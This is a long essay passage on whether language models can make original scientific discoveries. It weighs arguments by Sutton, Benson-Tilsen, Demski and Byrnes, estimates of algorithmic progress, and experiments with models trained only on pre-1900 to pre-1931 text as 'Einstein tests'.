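Ord's comparison with evolution is more helpful. Ord divides the puzzle of how evolution got from single cells to eyes and brains into two parts. The first is how to specify something unlike anything that exists. DNA can do this because a sequence written in four chemical letters specifies every organism, and mutations can lead step by step to any sequence. The second is how to tell whether the new thing is any good, and the environment tests this. Language models can already do the first, since any theory a person could write down is a sequence of tokens, but the second is harder for them.

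### Variation without evaluation

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks generative AI fails at this second problem. In a June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", he described discovery as producing candidates (variation), judging them (evaluation), and keeping the good ones to build on (selective retention). The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that his goal is an AI that does all three by itself over long periods.

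A generative model can give a different answer every time, but imitation provides no way to evaluate those answers. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 99 out of 100 reports recommend method A for making some drug, and one recommends method B, which works better. A perfect imitator would recommend A 99% of the time. It would do the same if B were worse, because the loss doesn't depend on which method works better.

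The obvious objection is that developers no longer stop at imitation. Reinforcement learning lets the model try both methods and strengthens the one that succeeds. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If B earns a reward of 1, A earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the odds of B go up by a factor of about 148, and its share rises from 1% to 60%. If you halve the penalty, its share rises above 99%.

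A defender of Sutton can point out that the formula only multiplies probabilities the model already assigns. If the model gave B a probability of $10^{-30}$, it would never try B or earn the reward. This limits a single round of training, but training has many rounds, and each starts from the model the last one produced. Evolution made eyes through many mutations, although no single mutation could have made one, because a patch of light-sensitive cells was already useful. Scientific problems vary a lot in whether partial progress scores better than none.

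Sutton's claim about science concerns "pure" generative AI, so he can grant that reinforcement learning adds evaluation. He still objects that the learning stops. The Decoder explains that a standard network's random starting weights provide variation, but mostly at the beginning. Later the network's structure grows rigid and it can lose the ability to learn. Sutton wants networks that keep renewing themselves.

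Sutton doesn't seem to regard this as a distant prospect. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also says catastrophic forgetting, where new training wipes out old skills, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he helped to develop. So he believes an ability is missing, but also that he knows much of what would supply it. Citing him in support of a long timeline without mentioning the second belief would be a mistake.

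People can also build the loop around a language model instead of inside it. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the model then revises the best ones. Zahavy accepts that this is powerful but objects that it needs a score to improve, whereas Einstein had none.

### Copied ideas and original ones

The arguments so far name a missing mechanism. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written debate with Abram Demski. Both came to the question through concern about the dangers of AI, and they agree that development should stop. They disagree about how soon the danger might arrive. Benson-Tilsen reasons roughly as follows:

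1. General intelligence probably takes several algorithmic ideas.
2. A given computer program doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't by default a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that present systems contain all or most of them.
4. So we know little about when AGI will come, and should spread our probability over a long period.

Step 3 depends on the distinction between copying an idea and arriving at it yourself. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a child mostly works out what a chair is independently and then attaches the word "chair" to the result, whereas a language model takes the concept from people who already had it. An idea you arrive at yourself needn't be new to the world, as with Boden's personal sense of creativity. On this view, AGI requires the ability to arrive at ideas independently, which is hard to learn from text. Mathematicians, for example,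 publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the hunches that made them give up on an approach.

Benson-Tilsen then asks what justifies extrapolating from the tasks AI has mastered to those it hasn't. He compares this to watching the number of horses pulling a carriage go from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but people had to invent engines first. He also thinks people drew only half the lesson from the success of language models. A machine that can hold a conversation may be more intelligent than we expected, or conversation may take less intelligence than we thought, and both are probably true to some extent.

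Demski answers that each training method has a ceiling, and the ceilings have been rising. Pretraining can at best reach the level of what people have written in large quantities. Training on human preferences can at best reach the level that people can recognise, which is higher, because most of us can judge a meal that we couldn't cook. Training on checkable answers can go as far as the checker can verify, and a program can check a proof that no person could have found. The companies changed methods in 2022 and again in 2024, which suggests to Demski that they can switch when the old approach slows down.

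He then describes two higher ceilings. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge is everything that follows from combining things people already know. It includes real discoveries. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, have unusually viscous blood. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson became the first to connect the two findings and suggest fish oil as a treatment. The "inductive closure" adds whatever generalisations the facts support, then everything that follows from those, and so on. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that models can do some of this. Language models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the code for it.

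Benson-Tilsen replies that the models in that experiment only connected a new label to ideas they already had. This seems right for simple functions, since a model that identifies "multiply by three and add two" had already learned multiplication. Neither closure includes abduction, so Zahavy could accept both and still maintain that a model can't jump. Demski's argument doesn't require a model to jump. He thinks an AI that could search, combine and implement every published idea about AI, without adding any of its own, would speed up human researchers enough for them to find the remaining ideas.

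An audience member at an earlier live debate between the two compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski can suggest a fix for each shortcoming, they argued, but there will always be another, so he should expect shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet. Demski answers that this is a good argument about AI safety, where the first shortcoming you miss might kill you, but a poor one about capability. Researchers who fail to make an AI more capable can try again, and with enough attempts they can succeed without a complete theory of intelligence.

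This is a good reply to the view that the theory must come first. It is less useful for predicting dates, because the number of attempts needed depends on the chance that each one works. If that chance is one in ten, researchers need ten attempts on average, and if it is one in a thousand, they need a thousand. Demski thinks the remaining ideas are mostly the ordinary kind that a competent researcher has several times in a career. Benson-Tilsen thinks they are the kind that most people never have, and that giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce them ten times as fast. He adds that the companies are mostly retrying on benchmarks, which favour short tasks with clear feedback, and may not be working on the problems that would lead to these ideas.

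They had a similar exchange about data. Benson-Tilsen objects that language models need far more text than a person does. Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child encounters. Some of these models reach the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replies that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answers that the budgets were tiny, and that a few years earlier he would have predicted even this result was impossible.

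Demski tried to spell out how AI could surpass people at almost everything by 2030. He found that either one or two more big changes in training would have to be enough, or scaling would have to get there before the money ran out around 2028. He lowered his probability from about 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen gives the companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to be largely uninformed. An even spread of probability that puts 4% on the next five years covers 125 years, so an estimate this low requires a positive reason to believe that the ideas are so hard to find. His reason is mainly his sense of how rare deep ideas have been.

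Benson-Tilsen and Demski agreed in 2025 that models did badly on unfamiliar problems, and Demski had found that the models' proofs of new theorems usually had a basic logical error hidden in them. This has partly changed. By late 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of open conjectures, and proof-checking software rejects such errors. Benson-Tilsen's list of things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years is more demanding. It includes inventing many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science without help, and matching the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

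### Learning that stops with training

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Sutton that a system has to keep learning, and argues that it can't pick up this ability by imitation. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines recording a program as it learns the video game Breakout from scratch, over a million rounds of practice, and training a network to imitate the recording. The network can learn to play the way the program played. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's weights while its own weights stayed fixed. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

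A language model is in the same position once training ends. It can read new material in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, but its weights don't change. Byrnes predicts that if developers removed every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on it into the context window, the model couldn't answer hard questions that went beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, you first have to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. A person builds up these layers over weeks, and her brain changes as she does. The model has to make sense of everything in the time it takes to produce one token, and then start again for the next.

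One reply is that the model can write notes to itself. Within a single pass, information moves only forward through the network's layers, so a model with 100 layers can take 100 steps in sequence. But when the model writes a token and reads it back, the result of the last layer returns to the first. Over 10,000 tokens it could take a million steps, although only a single token is passed back each time. Byrnes answers that the notes are no different from more pages of the textbook, so a model that couldn't understand the textbook in one pass won't understand its notes either.

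That doesn't follow if the notes are good. A note can explain a new idea using ideas already in the model's weights, for example by describing a matrix as a recipe for turning one arrow into another. With practice, a model might learn to write the explanations it finds easiest to use. Byrnes may be right that no series of such notes, each building on the last, could take a model as far as understanding eigenvectors, but he acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. Models trained only on text from before some discovery are a step towards running it.

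Notes are already proving useful for more ordinary purposes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and longer contexts will make them quite useful over 2026 and 2027, though it also describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored. Using notes in this way falls well short of inventing linear algebra, but it may be enough for a good deal of research, because a model that starts with most of human knowledge in its weights has less to learn on the job.

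Another reply is to let the weights change. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because adding new facts is easier than building new concepts on top of one another. Some people at AI companies are more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026.

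### What each argument rules out

Some of these arguments apply only to text prediction, including Sutton's complaint about evaluation and Benson-Tilsen's point that the false starts behind a discovery are never written down. In reinforcement learning, the model makes millions of its own false starts, and training strengthens the habits that helped it recover from them. The model therefore no longer depends on mathematicians to write down their habits, though the ones it learns may be different from theirs.

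Byrnes's argument applies more widely, to any system whose weights are fixed while it works, whether it learned by imitation or by reward. It doesn't apply to a system that keeps training on its own results, or to a series of models that each learn from the previous one's results. Byrnes also believes that language models couldn't get new concepts into their own weights this way, but he treats that as a separate claim. When a reader cited a recent system that seemed to make progress much as mathematicians do, he declined to argue the general point, but noted that the system depended on proof-checking software to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed.

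Zahavy's point about the missing error signal applies most widely, because any learner, whatever its memory or body, would have found very little wrong with Newton's predictions. But Einstein also had very little error to learn from, and nobody had trained him by rewarding improvements to the theory of gravity. He disliked unexplained coincidences and theories that didn't fit together, and he had acquired those dislikes elsewhere. A machine could acquire the same dislikes from problems that do have scores, as long as looking for a unifying idea helped it solve those problems, as it probably would in hard mathematics. But present training seldom rewards deciding that a theory everyone is happy with needs replacing, because the developers choose the problems.

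## What the history of AI says about ideas and engineering

Most of the big advances in AI didn't follow advances in understanding intelligence, which is evidence against the view that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. The best-known conclusion from this record is Sutton's (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, that over 70 years of research, general methods that can use ever more computing power have beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of the task "by a large margin".

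### The bitter lesson

Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching up to 200 million positions a second. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they took the result badly. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

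In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs that learned from recordings how likely one sound was to follow another beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning has since beaten the statistical programs with even less built-in knowledge. Similarly, computer vision researchers used to write programs that detected edges and cylinders, but networks now learn which features to detect.

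Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps straight away, so a researcher with a two-year project and a fixed computer is right to use it. But computers keep getting cheaper, and the hand-built parts eventually get in the way of methods that could use the extra power. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that builders should supply only search and learning, the methods for finding those contents.

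This counts against trying to program in a theory of space or of other people's motives, but less clearly against Deutsch's view. Sutton wrote, "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", and Deutsch wants the same, but they disagree about whether search and learning are enough to get it. Sutton also did not mean the essay as an endorsement of language models, although people often cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

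*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the playing strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of Go programs since 1990, with the computing power each used. In both games, ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of about 245 Elo points, enough for the stronger side to score about 80% against the weaker. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength in chess and 49% in Go.

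The chess figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programmers were improving their algorithms over the same decades, and a fitted line attributes those gains to computing power as well. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with far more hardware.

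### Ideas about training and ideas about thinking

Search and learning are also ideas that people had to come up with. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a version of this point in *A Better Lesson*, six days after Sutton's essay appeared. Networks that label images rely on convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position, so the network doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each part of a picture. People designed convolution into these networks, and they also choose the rest of the architecture and label the training images. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without human ingenuity when the ingenuity has only moved elsewhere.

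He is right that it moved, but the theory-first claim depends on where it moved to. Take two of the most important ideas behind language models:

- **Backpropagation** is how a training procedure works out which way to change each weight. It starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers.
- **The transformer**, an architecture from 2017, changed how networks read. The leading networks before it, called LSTMs, took in text one token at a time and squeezed everything so far into a memory of fixed size. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, and during training the network can process a whole passage at once, which suits modern chips very well.

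Both ideas are about how to train, meaning how to turn computing power into a better score on some task. Neither is an account of what an explanation is. The theory-first claim depends on a different kind of idea, about what thinking is.

AI engineering has taken some ideas from the study of brains and behavior. Artificial neurons began in 1943 as a simplified model of brain cells, convolution drew partly on experiments on the visual cortex of cats, and reinforcement learning borrowed from psychologists who studied how animals learn. But this research gave engineers hints about mechanism, which they could use without knowing how a cat, for example, understands what it sees.

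In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that manipulating symbols according to rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Similar theories of thinking guided much of AI research for decades. The resulting programs proved theorems and gave expert advice in narrow specialities, but they never acquired common sense. A Deutschian can fairly answer that the theory was wrong, and that its failure doesn't show a correct theory would be useless. Still, researchers later built systems for translation, image recognition and Go without having a correct theory of thinking.

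### How much came from better algorithms

Ideas about training matter, and several groups have tried to measure how much, usually by calculating the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with a tenth of the computing power, its gain is 10.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula for a model's prediction error,

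$$L=\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}},$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of parameters and $D_{\text{eff}}$ the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date of publication. A model from 2020 therefore counts as bigger than a model of the same size from 2015, and how much bigger is the estimate of algorithmic progress. On this estimate, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

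Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Over the same period, the computing power developers used grew about a millionfold. Because the two factors multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms. Hardware and spending contributed about six powers of ten, and algorithms a little over four. Under another way of dividing the credit, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement.

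The formula assumes that an algorithmic improvement gives the same multiplicative gain at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that this might be false, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even when they included other people's estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total stayed under 100, far below 22,000.

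They found much of the difference when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. At an easy performance target the transformer was about 8 times more efficient, and at a harder one 29 times. The reason is that its error falls faster as computing power grows. Suppose that the avoidable error of the LSTM falls as $aC^{-p}$, where $C$ is computing power, and that of the transformer as $bC^{-q}$, with $q$ larger than $p$. Setting the two errors equal gives a gain of

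$$f(C)=k\,C^{\,1-p/q}$$

for some constant $k$. If $p$ is three-quarters of $q$, then the gain grows tenfold whenever computing power grows ten-thousandfold, even if nobody has had a new idea in the meantime.

Their results, extended to the computing budgets of 2023, imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better rule for balancing model size against training data contributed 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the balancing rule together make up 88% of the total.

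A steady trend in algorithmic progress can come from one old idea that becomes more valuable as computing power grows, not only from a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger transformers of a recent design. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but gains nothing after an initial doubling when measured against ordinary transformers. The threefold yearly gain that the Google DeepMind report multiplies into "effective compute" may therefore depend on computing power continuing to grow.

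This gives some support to the view that AGI faces a conceptual bottleneck, since it suggests that a few major ideas produced most of the progress. But it also suggests that a major idea can look unimpressive at first. If the next one works well only at large scale, it may already have been published, with disappointing results on a small model.

These numbers are shaky. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the original analysis extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of computing power. A small error in the slope becomes a large one over that range. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and did no experiments on data.

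Data may be a large omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 on their benchmark, compared with 3.7 from better model designs. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering, for example by training a classifier to predict which web pages would help a model most. Such filtering is useful, but it isn't a theory of intelligence. The benchmark questions were fairly easy, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They also think better designs helped mainly by making training at great scale possible, which an experiment on small models can't show.

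Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 finished models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Techniques shared across the industry gave a 7.5-fold efficiency gain over the period, while the computing power behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Better methods mattered much more for small models. By the end of the period, major developers needed 50 times less computing power to reach the same modest score. But the data stop just as reinforcement learning on checkable problems was becoming a major source of progress.

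Epoch AI's review found published estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch's own best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The exact contributions of computing power and better methods to the best models are therefore unknown. Greater computing power seems to have contributed more, at least until early 2025, but that may be changing. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

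A deeper problem with using any of these figures against the conceptual bottleneck is that a compute-equivalent gain assumes the old method would eventually have reached the same result with enough computing power. People who argue that there is a bottleneck deny this for AGI. If no amount of computing power would give the old method some ability, then the idea that makes the ability possible has no finite compute-equivalent gain and can't be measured this way.

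### Claims that an ability needed a breakthrough

The Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, is one of the best-documented tests of an ability that people once thought was out of reach for AI. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but with "small" in place of "large," "it" is the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a test because working out what the pronoun refers to seemed to require common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems later passed the test.

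| Who and when | Claim | What happened | Was a new idea involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969 | Networks with one layer of adjustable weights can't compute some simple functions, and more layers probably won't help | The first part is a theorem and still holds. Networks with more layers overcame the limit in the 1980s | Yes, backpropagation |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1972 | Chess masters sense where to look, and programs that merely count out moves can't match this | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by counting out moves | Mostly refinements of an approach that Claude Shannon described in 1950 |
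| Hubert Dreyfus, 1972 | Nobody will give a machine common sense by writing down facts and rules | This has held up. Language models picked up much of it from text instead | Yes, about training |
| Piet Hut, 1997 | It may take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat a leading professional 19 years later | Yes, about search and training |
| Hector Levesque, 2010 | Winograd schemas require commonsense reasoning | Programs did little better than chance in 2016 and scored 90% by late 2019 | Yes, transformers trained on large amounts of text |
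| François Chollet, 2019 | The ARC puzzles need more than larger models of the existing kind | GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December, and 88% with much more computation | Yes, training models to reason at length |

People who said that a new idea was needed were right more often than their reputation suggests. Chollet is a good example, because making older language models bigger had barely helped with his puzzles. But in every case the new idea was about search or training, and nobody first worked out what intuition or common sense is.

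A missing idea also didn't always delay progress for long. In 2018, programs based on an early transformer did no better on one set of Winograd schemas than always giving the most common answer. A year later, the best programs scored about 90%. Backpropagation took longer, but mainly because few people noticed it. Its core was in print by 1970, a year after Minsky and Papert's book, but it became popular only in 1986.

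Dreyfus was wrong about what chess programs could achieve, but his description of good play now looks fairly accurate. AlphaZero, a 2017 program, relies more on a trained judgement of each position and less on searching far ahead than earlier programs did.

The row on Winograd schemas is the least favorable to optimists. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who was writing many of the test sentences, that clever engineers would find brute-force ways to pass without making any progress on understanding. Davis and his co-authors later agreed that this had happened. As of 2022, programs that chose the right noun generally couldn't pick out the right explanation for the choice. Current language models can explain such choices in plain words, so Hofstadter's complaint is somewhat weaker now, but his general warning that programs can pass a test without progress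 on understanding still applies.

### Steam engines and atomic bombs

Other technologies show both patterns. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. It wasted more than 99% of the energy in its coal, but mine owners had plenty of coal, so they bought it. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency by varying one part at a time and measuring the result, much as AI researchers do now. James Watt had already had a bigger idea, which was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines only in 1824, and he still believed that heat was a fluid. The theory proved very useful later on, and Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed his engine in the 1890s. (Newcomen did need some science, since his engine worked by air pressure and people had only understood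 that for a few decades.)

The atomic bomb couldn't have been developed this way. A piece of uranium below the critical mass doesn't produce even a small nuclear explosion. The isotope needed for a uranium bomb makes up less than 1% of the natural metal, and nobody would have built enormous factories to separate it without a calculation showing that it would be worthwhile. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made that calculation in 1940. Their estimate of the critical mass, about a pound, was far too low, but it persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously.

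Which of the two patterns a technology follows depends on whether a bad version works well enough to show its makers how to improve it, and whether they have the resources to keep trying. Language models have so far developed like steam engines. GPT-2 wrote poor essays, but they were good enough to suggest that a larger model would write better ones. Deutsch's view implies that building a machine that can create explanations is more like building the atomic bomb, with nothing to measure until the whole thing works. However, evolution produced this ability through steps that each worked.

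History can't settle this, because the cases are few and selective. Sutton's four fields all had an agreed measure of success, such as games won, words transcribed or images labelled, and search and learning should do best where such a measure exists. If some part of thinking has no such measure, methods that need one would have made little progress on it, and Sutton would have had no success there to write about. The table also over-represents failed predictions of impossibility, because these make good stories, whereas correct ones just look like problems nobody has solved yet.

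## Experiments that withhold a discovery and ask a model to make it

Researchers choose what a language model reads, so they can withhold a discovery and see whether the model makes it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such an experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis offered this "Einstein test" as an indicator of true AGI.

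A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper, so the data would already contain the idea that Zahavy treats as the decisive jump. The system would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein another four years. But a test of the jump itself would need data that stops at the end of 1906.

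Five academics published a stricter version of the test in May 2026. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough only after the developers hand over their system's design and training procedure, so nobody can tune the system to find it. The committee assembles what people knew before the breakthrough, and the testers tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, without stressing the clues that later turned out to matter. The system may also ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that were possible in that period. To pass, the system must declare that it has an answer, and the answer must be formally equivalent to the historical discovery or go beyond it.

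A model's failure to find general relativity would show much less than its success, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it, and they all had general intelligence. If AGI means something like median human ability, as in the Google DeepMind report, the test is far too hard. It makes more sense under Hassabis's definition, which requires the full range of human abilities, including Einstein's.

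### Models that stop in the past

The attempts so far have used small models. The most direct is Machina Mirabilis, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla hoped it would derive quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature by Philip Ball in *Nature*, Hla gave the model descriptions of physical effects that were already observable at the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model mostly failed. It could write plausible sentences in the style of old physics books, but it didn't seem to grasp how the phenomena were related.

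Its best answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't make them any faster, whereas light of a higher frequency does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the frequency:

$$E = hf.$$

Each electron absorbs one packet of light, so brighter light means more packets but not bigger ones. The suggestion from Hla's model was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This sounds similar, but it doesn't explain why the electrons behave as they do because it leaves out the link between energy and frequency.

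The idea may not have been new either. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes described X-rays, discovered two years earlier, as a succession of independent pulses. If his theory was in the training data, the model could have applied it to ordinary light. That would be a small but fairly apt combination, in Boden's sense. A strict cutoff date keeps out later answers, but not earlier ideas that happen to resemble them.

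The prompts also helped the model. A person had chosen the puzzles, and a prompt that describes Einstein's lift thought experiment supplies the most original part of his argument. The model failed even with this help, but it could do little in general. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Most of the questions offer four answers, so guessing gets about 25% right.

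| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions probably mention things that nobody had heard of in 1900, which puts the older models at a slight disadvantage. Even so, a model that scores no better than chance on school science would not find relativity, so its failure would not be evidence about whether language models in general can make Zahavy's jump.

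Talkie is the largest of the three historical models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They want to know whether such models can arrive at inventions from just after the cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the universal computer that Turing described in 1936, but the tests they have published so far are more limited.

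In one experiment, Levine and colleagues showed the model a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. It had 100 attempts at each problem. All its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the example encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that makes small changes to an example will sometimes make the right one by luck if it has 100 attempts. A better reason for interest is that larger versions of the model did better, though the improvement was slow.

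Levine and colleagues also built a twin of Talkie with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on modern web text. This helps separate the effect of old data from the effect of a small model. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

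They blame much of the remaining gap on bad scans. Every page from before 1931 had to go through text recognition software, which garbles words and layouts. With the same computing power, a model trained on conventional scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages, which is worse. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that every available model differs from a historical one in more than its cutoff date.

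### How to check a cutoff

Later knowledge gets into these models easily. An early version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can occur because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and because a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues discuss another historical model that reproduced the words "Digitized by Google".

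Fine-tuning can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade Talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and an early version ended up writing in numbered lists, as chatbots often do. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose 54 billion tokens of training text end in 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, every word of each example answer had to come from a passage written before the cutoff, except for common function words such as "the" and "this".

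They then checked the cutoff in two ways, using 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The first measures how surprising the model finds a description of each event:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Here $p(\text{text})$ is the probability the model gives the description. If the model gives an 80-byte sentence a probability of $2^{-80}$, the surprise is one bit per byte. Historical models showed higher surprise for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries. In the second check, the model has to explain an event and give its year. Correct answers count as knowledge for events before the cutoff and suggest a leak for later ones.

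Both checks are sensible but too coarse for an Einstein test. A single encyclopedia article about relativity in the training text would hardly affect an average over 2,344 events, but it would ruin the experiment. Testers would also have to search the training text for the discovery itself, including descriptions that don't use its modern name, and release the text so that others could search it too.

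Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would be much easier, but it doesn't reliably work. Yakura and colleagues point out that the model's later knowledge still influences its answers, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes another shortcut by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology, so that a model can't look up the answer by name. But physicists recognise the photoelectric effect when it is described in plain words, and a model that has read thousands of physics books might too.

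### Hiding a law instead of a date

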